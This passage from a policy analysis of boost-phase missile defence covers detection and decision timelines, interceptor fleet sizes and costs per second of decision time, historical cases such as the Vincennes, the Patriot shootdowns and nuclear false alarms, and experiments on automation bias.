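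Most of these features appear too late to help at the first opportunity to fire. Wilkening thought the plume might show whether the rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, but that even this could be unreliable when the defence launches an interceptor. Waiting another 30 seconds would usually let the defence see a solid-fuelled missile's first stage burn out, which Barton and colleagues considered useful for identifying it. The wait would help less with their liquid-fuelled missile, whose first stage burns for two minutes. If cloud hides the ignition from the satellites, the defence also does not know how long the rocket took to climb seven kilometres, so it cannot use that time as a clue to the rocket's type.

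Even precise brightness measurements can only identify the rocket, not the purpose of the launch, because a missile produces the same plume in a test and in an attack. A satellite launcher built from missile stages may also look much like the missile.

Prior notice is different because it can provide direct evidence of intent and takes no time from the engagement. If a launch matches the site, hour and heading a government announced, the operators have a good reason to hold fire. But the notice could be deceptive, and a lack of notice proves little because some governments test missiles without warning. Intelligence about preparations at the site can help whether or not the launch was announced.

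The number of launches is the only other strong clue to intent. Ten ICBMs launched from several bases within a minute would be very hard to explain as a test. But a single launch could still be an attack, and if the operators wait to see whether a second missile follows, they may lose the chance to stop the first.

Barton and colleagues concluded that by the time the defence could confidently identify an ICBM attack, it would be too late to intercept the missile. In many cases, the defence would have to fire at every large rocket not known before launch to be harmless. This conclusion rests on the assumption that little is known about the adversary's missiles. When the group wrote, neither North Korea nor Iran had tested an ICBM. North Korea has since flown several types, giving the United States a chance to record their plumes and acceleration. That should make those missiles easier to recognise,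 but it does not help distinguish a test from an attack.

### What newer satellites and software could save

According to Barton and colleagues, replacing DSP with satellites like the hypothetical ones in the 2003 study would save 20 seconds against a solid-fuelled missile and 15 seconds against a liquid-fuelled one. Most of the saving comes from observing the Earth more often. A DSP satellite scans it once every ten seconds, so it needs about half a minute to record enough positions to track a missile.

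The United States has since replaced much of this capability. Between 2011 and 2022 it launched six Space-Based Infrared System satellites into geosynchronous orbit, and it is now adding infrared satellites in low orbit. It has not published how quickly any of them can produce a firing solution. The 45- and 65-second estimates already assume a modern system, so the new satellites may have made them realistic without shortening them. Lamb's 2026 timetable still uses the estimate for solid-fuelled missiles.

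Finer resolution could also shorten tracking. Wilkening calculated that if each pixel covered half a kilometre on the ground instead of one, satellites could track most of the missiles he studied in less than five seconds. Such sensors would cost more, have a narrower field of view and take longer to scan. A lower orbit also gives finer detail. A telescope at 1,000 kilometres can resolve features about 36 times smaller than the same telescope could at 36,000 kilometres.

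Even a closer sensor has to pick out the missile's plume against the warm Earth. Wilkening expected little help in the boost phase from the low-orbit system the United States was planning in 2004. Its most important sensor was designed to track objects against the cold background of space and would not have detected a missile until late in its burn.

A machine-learning classifier might identify the probable missile type sooner by combining brightness, acceleration and heading data from several satellites instead of testing each separately. Machine learning might also predict the rest of the burn by comparing the track with those of earlier flights. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning and better or more widely distributed sensors might speed up both the trajectory estimate and the decision to fire, but calls the improvements "as-yet-unquantified". Any claim that artificial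 intelligence will add a particular number of seconds is therefore a forecast until someone publishes measured times.

After detection, such methods could save at most 15 seconds against a solid-fuelled missile and 20 against a liquid-fuelled one, even if tracking took no time. A real tracker would save less, because it has to observe the rocket move before it can estimate a heading. In cloudy weather, software cannot shorten the 30 or 45 seconds the missile needs to climb into view, but an airborne radar could, since cloud does not block its signal. Software also cannot observe the end of the first stage, or a turn, before it happens.

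Classification software also needs examples to learn from, and a new missile may have flown only a few times, or never, before it is used in an attack. Governments have recorded many tests and satellite launches, but no country has ever attacked another with a nuclear-armed ICBM, so software meant to identify a launch's intent can't be trained or tested on a real attack.

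## How many seconds are left for a decision, and what does each one cost?

An interceptor must reach the missile before burnout, so once the defence has a firing solution, every second a person spends deciding leaves the interceptor less time to fly. A defender with interceptors in orbit can compensate by deploying more of them, but the number needed rises steeply. The American Physical Society estimated that allowing 30 seconds for a decision would more than double the fleet required against solid-fuelled North Korean missiles.

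### The time budget

The decision time is what remains of the burn after the other steps:

decision time = burn time − time to firing solution − fly-out time − safety margin

The safety margin is needed because a missile can reach nearer targets without completing its burn. The example below assumes a margin of five seconds and an interceptor that averages four kilometres per second. The burn and detection times are rounded from the estimates in the previous two sections.

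| Missile | Burn time | Firing solution | Time left after margin | Interceptor's greatest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuelled ICBM | 180 s | 45 s | 130 s | 520 km |
| Liquid-fuelled ICBM | 240 s | 65 s | 170 s | 680 km |
| Fast-burn booster | 60 s | 45 s | 10 s | 40 km |

The time left has to cover both the decision and the interceptor's flight. Against the solid-fuelled missile, if the nearest interceptor is 400 kilometres from the meeting point, it needs 100 seconds to get there, which leaves 30 seconds to decide. At 500 kilometres, only five seconds remain. The decision time in an orbital defence therefore depends on where the satellites are when the missile takes off, and the attacker chooses when to launch.

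An orbital defence has no decision time against a fast-burn booster. Stein and colleagues give roughly 340 kilometres as a likely altitude for the satellites, while Carter's fast-burn missiles would burn out at 80 to 90 kilometres. An interceptor directly overhead would have to descend about 250 kilometres, which takes more than 60 seconds at four kilometres per second, so to arrive before burnout it would have to be fired before the missile was launched.

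The 45 seconds in the fast-burn row is based on ordinary solid-fuelled missiles, so it slightly understates the time the defence would have. A missile that accelerates three times as hard would climb out of the cloud sooner. If that brought the firing solution forward to 30 seconds, the interceptor would have 25 seconds and a reach of 100 kilometres, still well short of what it needs.

### What a pause does to the size of the fleet

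An orbiting interceptor can defend roughly a circle of the Earth's surface beneath it. The radius of the circle is the interceptor's reach, R, which equals its speed v multiplied by the time left t. Because the satellites keep moving, the defender needs enough circles to cover the whole band of the Earth that they pass over. If the band has area A, the smallest possible fleet is

N = A ÷ πR² = A ÷ πv²t²

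Orbits that reach 45 degrees north and south pass over about 360 million square kilometres. Each interceptor can cover a circle with a radius of 520 kilometres, or 0.85 million square kilometres, so the defender needs at least 425 interceptors to keep one within reach of a single solid-fuelled missile. Analysts call this number the absentee ratio because the other 424 are out of range.

The number of interceptors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the time left for the intercept. If t is the time available without a pause, allowing d seconds for a decision multiplies the fleet size by (t ÷ (t − d))². For the solid-fuelled missile, t is 130 seconds, so a 30-second pause multiplies the fleet size by (130 ÷ 100)², or about 1.7, which raises the minimum from 425 interceptors to about 720.

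| Pause for a decision | Growth of fleet, solid-fuelled ICBM | Growth of fleet, liquid-fuelled ICBM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.08 times | 1.06 times |
| 10 s | 1.17 times | 1.13 times |
| 20 s | 1.40 times | 1.28 times |
| 30 s | 1.69 times | 1.47 times |
| 60 s | 3.45 times | 2.39 times |

Each second of waiting adds more to the required fleet than the one before. Against the solid-fuelled missile, the first second adds about 1.5 per cent. After a full minute, the next second adds nearly 3 per cent to a fleet that is already more than three times its original size.

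A defender has to allow for decision time years in advance, when choosing how many interceptors to build. If operators pause for 30 seconds with a fleet designed for no pause, the circle each interceptor can cover shrinks to (100 ÷ 130)², or 59 per cent, of its original area. There is then up to a four-in-ten chance that no interceptor can still reach the missile. An attacker who tracks the satellites could try to launch when the nearest one is far away.

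### What the simple formula leaves out

An interceptor takes time to reach full speed, and it usually has to descend as well as travel sideways. Both effects make the penalty for a pause larger than the formula implies, as a comparison with the American Physical Society's more detailed calculation shows.

The society assumed that interceptors launch 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18's ignition and must hit it by 165 seconds, which gives them 120 seconds to reach it. A 30-second pause before launch leaves 90 seconds, which by the simple formula should multiply the fleet by (120 ÷ 90)², or about 1.8. The society's own estimate rises by more, from 1,600 interceptors to 3,600, a factor of 2.25.

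Acceleration explains much of the difference. The society's interceptor accelerates at 10 g and takes 41 seconds to reach four kilometres per second, so it covers about 80 kilometres in that time instead of the 160 it would cover at full speed. This gives it a reach of about 400 kilometres without a pause and 280 with one, so the pause doubles the fleet required. If the interceptor also has to descend 100 kilometres to meet the missile, the fleet must grow by a factor of 2.2, which is very close to the society's result.

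These corrections matter less for the Hwasong-15, whose long burn gives an interceptor 220 seconds. For a 30-second pause, the simple formula multiplies the number of interceptors needed by 1.3. The society's estimate for four such missiles launched within about three minutes rises from 1,600 interceptors to 2,200, a factor of 1.4.

The five-second margin is also too small for many targets. The society's limit of 165 seconds for the Hwasong-18 does not cover Alaska or the northern parts of the lower 48 states. The defence would have to hit the missile ten seconds earlier to protect northern cities and 20 seconds earlier to protect Alaska. Protecting Alaska would require a fleet about 1.6 times as large, even if nobody paused to decide.

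A salvo of ten missiles launched close together from one area requires ten interceptors within reach, so the society estimates that defending against ten Hwasong-18s would take 16,000 interceptors with no decision time and 36,000 with 30 seconds. If the attacker spaced the launches at least 200 seconds apart, the satellites' motion would refill the gaps and the defence could treat each launch separately, but an attacker has no reason to space them out.

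The estimates also assume that every interceptor works. Stein and colleagues point out that sending two at each missile would double the fleet. Choosing orbits carefully could reduce the fleet, because satellites bunch together near the highest latitude of their orbits. A defender who exploited this might need as few as half the interceptors. The American Physical Society doubted that the full reduction was achievable, because missiles aimed at different parts of the United States burn out at quite different latitudes.

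### How much decision time the studies allowed

Barton and colleagues (2003) and the American Physical Society (2025) both added any decision time to the 45 or 65 seconds needed for a firing solution. The 2025 study compared decision times of zero and 30 seconds. *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (National Research Council, 2012) plotted coverage for the same two times.

Wilkening's analysis included no separate time for a decision. A local commander had to give the order within the five-second minimum for tracking, so a person would have had a few seconds at most.

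Williams and Dahlgren compared total delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. If a firing solution for a liquid-fuelled missile takes 65 seconds, the longest delay leaves ten seconds for a decision. The 50-second delay would require a faster sensor, and the 30-second delay is shorter than the 35 seconds Wilkening calculated even for an airborne radar close to the launch site.

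Stein and colleagues also used a single figure for all the time before the interceptor's launch, and tested 15, 30 and 45 seconds. They compared their results with the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) May 2026 estimate of 7,800 interceptors for ten missiles. CBO did not state how soon the interceptors would launch, but Stein and colleagues inferred from their model that it had assumed about 15 seconds.

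| Study | Time before interceptor launch | Decision time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues (2003 study) | 45 s solid, 65 s liquid | Added separately | A surface-based interceptor needs about 5 km/s against a liquid-fuelled North Korean ICBM and 6.5 km/s against a solid-fuelled one |
| Wilkening | 37 s solid, 48 s liquid with satellites | A few seconds at most | Airborne radar could save 8 to 13 s near North Korea |
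| National Research Council | 45 s solid, 60 s liquid | 0 and 30 s | About 700 satellites against liquid-fuelled ICBMs, 1,600–2,000 against solid-fuelled |
| Williams and Dahlgren | 30, 50 or 75 s in total | Included in total | Drones with 4–5 km/s interceptors could stop a liquid-fuelled North Korean ICBM |
| American Physical Society (2025) | 45 s solid, 65 s liquid | 0 and 30 s | 400 or 500 orbital interceptors for one Hwasong-15; 1,600 or 3,600 for one Hwasong-18 |
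| Stein and colleagues | 15, 30 or 45 s in total | Included in total | Over 5,000 orbital interceptors for a few North Korean ICBMs with a 100 s burn, at 30 s and 4 km/s |
| CBO (2026) | About 15 s, as Stein and colleagues infer | Practically none | 7,800 orbital interceptors for ten targets |

A 15-second delay would leave nobody any time to decide, and the defence would have to fire about 15 seconds before a solid-fuelled missile had cleared thick cloud. Stein and colleagues say a delay this short would depend on a technological breakthrough. The National Research Council had concluded that firing earlier than its own timelines allowed would be counterproductive, even if a sensor could detect the launch immediately.

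The inferred 15 seconds would explain most of the gap between CBO's fleet and the American Physical Society's. CBO's fleet works out to 780 interceptors per missile, while the society's estimate is 1,600 for a single Hwasong-18. If the society's interceptors could leave after 15 seconds instead of 45, the same arithmetic would cut its estimate to about 950. The remaining difference could easily come from a faster interceptor or a slower missile.

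Much of the other disagreement comes from the choice of missile. Stein and colleagues' scenario of more than 5,000 interceptors uses a hypothetical North Korean missile that burns for 100 seconds. They chose it to show how much burn time matters, and noted that North Korea might not be able to build one yet. For Russia's liquid-fuelled Sarmat, they allowed 245 seconds of burn and another 100 to release its warheads, so their estimated fleet was far smaller. But an interceptor arriving near the end of that period would be too late to stop most of the warheads.

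### What a second costs

The American Physical Society put the initial cost of 400 interceptors at $8 billion to $13 billion, or roughly $20 million to $32 million each, including launch. Against ten Hwasong-15s, allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed from 4,000 to 5,500. At that price, the extra 1,500 would cost $30 billion to $48 billion, or $1 billion to $1.6 billion per second of decision time.

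Against ten Hwasong-18s, the same pause requires 20,000 extra interceptors. They would cost $400 billion to $640 billion, or $13 billion to $21 billion for each second of the pause. Each second a person takes to decide therefore costs more than ten times as much against the faster missile. All these interceptors would also need replacing within a few years.

The unit prices may be too high. The society took them from the 2012 National Academies study, and launch has become much cheaper since then. By the society's figures, SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can carry a tonne to orbit for between a ninth and a sixteenth of the price the study assumed. But launch accounts for only about 40 per cent of the estimated cost, so even free launches would leave about 60 per cent of it. The hardware might also become cheaper, as it has for commercial satellites, although the society knew of no US military programme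 that had achieved such savings for a whole system.

In 2025, CBO updated older estimates of the cost of orbital defences, which ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000 (C4ISRNET, 2025). The fleets came from CBO's own 2004 study and the National Academies report. Cheaper launches reduced the totals to $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, a saving of 30 to 40 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). CBO warned that North Korea's larger and more sophisticated missile force could push the cost back up.

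In 2026, CBO estimated that a national missile defence like the one in President Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with orbital interceptors making up about 60 per cent of the total. Without them, the cost would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026), so the orbital layer accounts for roughly $740 billion.

| Estimate | Fleet | Cost | Cost per place in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
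| National Research Council, 2012 | 650 satellites | $300 billion over the system's life | $460 million |
| CBO, 2025, lowest case | 1,300 interceptors | $161 billion over 20 years | $124 million |
| CBO, 2025, highest case | 2,000 interceptors | $542 billion over 20 years | $271 million |
| CBO, 2026 | 7,800 interceptors | About $740 billion over 20 years | $95 million |

The last column is the cost, including replacements for satellites that wear out, divided by the size of the fleet. The comparison is rough because the estimates are in dollars of different years and cover somewhat different things. Still, the cost of keeping one interceptor in orbit has fallen sharply since 2012, while the total cost has risen because the defence is supposed to handle more missiles at once.

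Most of CBO's 2026 figure is for replacement satellites. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate* reports that CBO assumed each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years. The first 7,800 would cost about $170 billion. The defender would have to buy four such fleets over 20 years, for nearly $690 billion.

If CBO did assume a 15-second delay, its estimate leaves out the cost of giving humans time to decide. Suppose the missiles burn like the Hwasong-18 and the interceptors perform like the American Physical Society's. Waiting the usual 45 seconds for a firing solution would raise the fleet from 7,800 interceptors to about 13,000, and another 30 seconds for a decision would raise it to about 27,000. At $22 million each, the interceptors added for those 30 seconds would cost about $300 billion, or $10 billion a second, not counting replacements.

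Stein and colleagues reached much lower totals for some fleets because they priced each interceptor at $1.3 million, excluding launch costs. That figure is a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation. They chose it to be generous to the defence and thought it unlikely that anyone would achieve it. The interceptors the United States already buys for its ships cost $27 million to $30 million each, though that price includes a large booster rocket.

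The Pentagon disputes CBO's costs. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that CBO's price for the interceptors does not meet the programme's affordability targets and that the Pentagon is pressing companies for cheaper designs. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports Guetlein's estimate of $185 billion for the whole programme, which many observers consider far too low. Because the Pentagon has published so little about its plans, CBO had to base its estimate on its own architecture, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as "notional".

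Guetlein has also told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce orbital interceptors if they prove unaffordable. This gives the programme a reason to shorten the time allowed for a decision, because the saving is large, immediate and easy to calculate. The consequences of a mistaken interception are much harder to include in a budget.

### Faster interceptors

A faster interceptor covers the same distance in less time, which leaves more time for a decision. Against the solid-fuelled missile, an interceptor that averages four kilometres per second needs all 130 seconds to cover 520 kilometres. At five kilometres per second it would need 104 seconds, leaving 26 for a decision, and at six it would leave 43.

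Faster interceptors are heavier, because the propellant a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach, and heavier interceptors cost more to put into orbit. Barton and colleagues found that a two-stage interceptor with a speed of four kilometres per second gave the lightest fleet overall. They considered speeds much above five kilometres per second very ambitious.

Stein and colleagues found that fleets at four and six kilometres per second would cost about the same, because the faster interceptors are heavier but fewer are needed. The fleet at eight kilometres per second was the smallest but the most expensive. On these figures, choosing six kilometres per second over four might give a defender more decision time for little extra money. But the model assumes the same price for every interceptor, excluding launch, and its designers expected faster ones to cost more in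 practice. They also noted that a failed American test in 1992 was meant to try out an interceptor with a speed of only two kilometres per second.

Interceptors on the ground or at sea face the same problem more severely, because they start from rest in thick air. Williams and Dahlgren compiled the masses below from earlier studies. In Barton and colleagues' designs, an interceptor that reaches 5 kilometres per second weighs 2.3 tonnes, one that reaches 6.5 weighs 16.9 tonnes, and one that reaches 10 weighs 65.6 tonnes, far more than a Minuteman III. In 2004 CBO estimated only 17 tonnes for a 10-kilometre-per-second interceptor, mainly because it assumed a kill vehicle of 30 kilograms instead of 94.

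### Ships, drones and fighters near a small country

A defender who can get close to the launch site needs far fewer interceptors than one who relies on satellites, but any delay in firing shortens the interceptors' reach. The American Physical Society calculated that 30 seconds of decision time would reduce the reach of a five-kilometre-per-second interceptor by about 120 kilometres against a Hwasong-15 and 135 against a Hwasong-18. Each second of decision time would therefore require the ship or aircraft to wait about four kilometres closer to the missile's path.

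There is little room to place interceptors near North Korea. The society assumed that North Korean defences could reach either 100 or 200 kilometres out to sea. With the shorter range, a five-kilometre-per-second interceptor fired from a strip of the Sea of Japan as soon as there was a firing solution could stop a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston. With the longer range, that strip almost disappears.

For a Hwasong-18 bound for Los Angeles, the society found only a very small area, and only with the shorter defensive range. A 30-second pause would eliminate that area.

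The defence can also gain some time by choosing to protect less territory. To protect the whole United States, it would have to hit a Hwasong-15 by about 260 seconds after launch. A missile heading towards Los Angeles is not fast enough to reach the city until 285 seconds after launch, so the defence could use some of the extra 25 seconds for a decision. But a missile on that heading could reach the Aleutian Islands if its boost ended earlier, and the defence does not know the target in advance, so a commander who used the extra time would be accepting a risk to part of Alaska.

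Ships can stay in position for months, but their launch tubes limit the size of the interceptor. The American Physical Society put the highest speed of an interceptor that would fit a US Navy destroyer's tubes at about 4.5 kilometres per second. The National Research Council had concluded that an interceptor at this speed could not stop even a liquid-fuelled ICBM from North Korea unless the interceptor was based in North Korea or China. The society found that it could do so from a narrow band of sea, but only if it was launched with no pause for a decision. The findings probably differ mainly because the Council's missile burned for 250 seconds, while the society's, the Hwasong-15, burns for 289.

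A ship is better placed to intercept a missile that flies towards it. The National Research Council thought that a ship might stop a North Korean missile aimed at Hawaii, since the missile's path crosses waters where the US Navy can operate. The interceptor would need a more agile kill vehicle than the Navy had planned. This defence would not protect the rest of the United States.

Drones can carry interceptors to about 15 kilometres, above most of the air that slows a rocket launched from a ship. In Williams and Dahlgren's simulations of a North Korean attack, shortening the delay from 75 to 30 seconds let a drone's interceptors defend more of North America and, for some targets, left time for a second shot. The American Physical Society agreed that drones could work against the Hwasong-15 if they could get close enough safely, but found that they could not reliably stop the Hwasong-18.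 It also said that nobody had studied how many drones would be needed.

Fighters are less suitable. With existing air-to-air missiles, which can steer only within the atmosphere, they would have to fly within 100 to 200 kilometres of the launch site, over North Korea. A new interceptor could have a longer range, but fighters cannot stay in the air for long. Williams and Dahlgren cite CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review*, which put a continuous patrol of 30 to 60 F-35s at $20 billion a year. They thought the cost could be much lower if the aircraft flew only during a crisis. Crisis-only patrols might also give the crews more warning and clearer orders, but would leave no boost-phase defence against a surprise attack.

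### Lasers

A laser's time budget has no fly-out time, but the beam has to stay on each missile for 5 to 20 seconds. In Barton and colleagues' analysis, the beam could disable a missile only above 60 kilometres, where the air is thin. By Carter's figures, a missile like the MX would pass that altitude about 90 seconds after ignition. The defence has its firing solution at 45 seconds, so a person could take the next 45 seconds to decide without delaying the shot.

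After that, the laser would have about 85 seconds before the safety margin. If each missile took 20 seconds, one laser could disable four of them. Waiting another 20 seconds would mean disabling one fewer, so the loss from waiting grows linearly rather than with the inverse square. Against a single missile, a laser could allow its operator more than a minute and a half in total, far longer than any interceptor would allow unless it were very close.

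Salvos would quickly use up this advantage. The National Research Council examined the Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747 that the Pentagon had planned to use against missiles in their boost phase. At most two aircraft would have been within range at once, and each could attack only one missile at a time. At 20 seconds per missile, they could have disabled only eight out of ten, even if the decision took no longer than the first 45 seconds. Keeping two aircraft on patrol would have required a fleet of seven.

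The Airborne Laser destroyed several target missiles in tests, but only at ranges the Council considered too short to be useful. It would often have had to fly in hostile airspace to reach an ICBM. The Pentagon reduced the programme to a research project, and the American Physical Society reports wide agreement that no laser able to stop an ICBM during boost will be feasible within the 15 years its study covered.

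Fast-burn missiles would also remove most of a laser's spare time. A missile that burned out after 60 seconds at 85 kilometres would spend about the last ten seconds of its burn above 60 kilometres. With a five-second margin, one laser could disable at most one missile, and only if it fired the moment the missile came within range.

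## What can a person decide in a few seconds?

In five seconds, a trained operator can read a warning and press a button but has almost no chance to check whether the warning is right. Comparing it with other evidence can take tens of seconds, and consulting a superior takes about a minute even when everything goes smoothly. Every second of waiting makes an orbital defence more expensive, so its designers have a strong reason to allow little more time than the operator needs to press the button.

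### Reacting, checking and consulting

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. Choosing between several responses takes longer, but usually less than a second.

These times apply only if the person already knows what the signal means. Working out an unfamiliar situation takes several seconds more. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites research on drivers who take over from an automated car. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of their surroundings. Understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helped little.

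The comparison with missile defence is loose, because a driver looks at a familiar kind of scene while a missile-defence officer looks at software-generated symbols. Without new data, studying the symbols for longer will not reveal whether the software is wrong.

To check a recommendation, the officer needs evidence that does not depend on it, such as data from a different sensor. If that evidence is on the same screen, seven to ten seconds, a common limit in experiments, may be enough for a simple comparison. If it is on another console or in another building, the officer has to ask someone. Consulting a superior takes longer still, because the superior must first understand what is happening. One of the few consultations with a public timeline took place aboard an American cruiser in 1988.

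### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had less than a minute for the final decision.

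The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly, recording a civilian transponder code and a steady climb. But about three minutes after the first detection, an operator picked up a military transponder signal and attributed it to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew began to treat the airliner as an F-14.

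A minute later Rogers told the admiral commanding the task force that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the *Vincennes* intended to fire at a range of 20 nautical miles. According to the inquiry, the admiral replied in the same minute, agreeing but telling the ship to warn the aircraft first. His staff had airline schedules in their operations office but had not plotted them in the command room, so he consented without adding any new evidence about the aircraft.

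When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers held fire because his ship had detected no radar emissions from it. A crew member then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was still climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed these reports on without looking at the console directly in front of him, which would have shown the climb at once. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report.

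The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from its true altitude.

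Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as one in which people overruled a machine that was right. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But Crowe pointed out in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It gave the crew an accurate altitude and transponder code, and they had to identify the aircraft themselves.

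### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot, a US air-defence system that can fire automatically, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the operators fired in self-defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing the US Army researcher John Hawley, says less than ten seconds passed from detection to impact, but the British military inquiry said the operators had about a minute to decide.

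The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire without a deliberate human step. On 2 April 2003 another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy, reports that the operator ordered the battery into operating mode without examining the track. The system fired by itself a few seconds later and killed the pilot. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the plane as friendly.

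The Army had added a human approval to the process, and the officer in charge gave it by readying the launchers. Hawley concluded that the officer either did not know or did not remember that this would let the system fire.

### The warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

People caught machine errors in several false alarms of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the error to test data that had accidentally entered the live warning system.

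In this case, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. A telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when word came that the alarm was false, the archive reports. The error was discovered in time, but NORAD had first reached the wrong conclusion after several minutes of assessment.

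*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At 2.26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution.

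Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data showing an attack were false. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to the command posts, and these data showed no missiles. The supposed attack followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different versions of it. Engineers later found that a faulty chip had randomly replaced zeros with twos in the messages that gave the number of missiles.

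The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to Carter. The same equipment had failed on 28 May, producing six seconds of false data that the staff immediately recognised as an anomaly. This shows that people can sometimes spot an error very quickly, although in this case the staff had nothing to lose by waiting.

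Command post staff also had plenty of practice. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officers. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried that this familiarity had bred complacency, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

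In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to assess the warning and reported it as a false alarm. Petrov later said he doubted the warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had detected nothing.

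### Why the minutes helped

In 1980 and 1983 people had a second source of evidence and time to wait for it. An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, so they could still respond after a few minutes' delay. Starting the bombers' engines was also easy to reverse.

Boost-phase defence gives operators much less time and confirming evidence than Petrov had. Surface radars usually detect the missile too late to confirm the satellites' report, and each second of waiting brings the missile closer to burnout. Petrov's strongest reason for doubting the warning was that five missiles were too few for an American first strike on the Soviet Union. That reasoning would not work for an operator defending against North Korea, because the defence is meant to stop attacks of about that size.

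Extra time does not guarantee a good decision. Rogers had about four minutes' warning. CNA describes a clearer case from Afghanistan in February 2010, when a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and mistook them for an enemy force. Image analysts had told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the troops who ordered the attack. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

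In both cases someone on the American side had the right information, but the person who decided did not receive it. Rogers also believed that waiting could cost the ship. An officer who thinks a nuclear missile is on its way to an American city would feel similar pressure, although later layers of defence might still stop it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system has given no warning. Most of the experiments below measure only the first kind of error.

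Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. On the easier images, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong. The estimate for 702 civilians of similar age and education was 18 per cent.

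The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because only about half of the trials included correct advice and the cadets were usually right without help. In many of these "rejections", the cadet probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

The main result is encouraging, but the task made wrong advice fairly easy to resist. The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and on the easier images they could check every feature against a guide.

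Medical specialists yielded to wrong advice at a similar rate in an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. This was no more frequent under a time limit, but the experts then relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger.

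Other research on time pressure gives mixed results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted an AI's advice more often when they had longer to decide. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also more likely to reject good advice. Taking longer seemed to protect them less against wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

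Experience with the task probably reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found this bias with four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work, and several of the studies that found it used online volunteers who had little reason to check the advice.

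Military-style experiments on members of the public have produced larger effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants identified it from memory, received a robot's random opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. They had no deadline, so haste cannot explain the result. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in their first ones.

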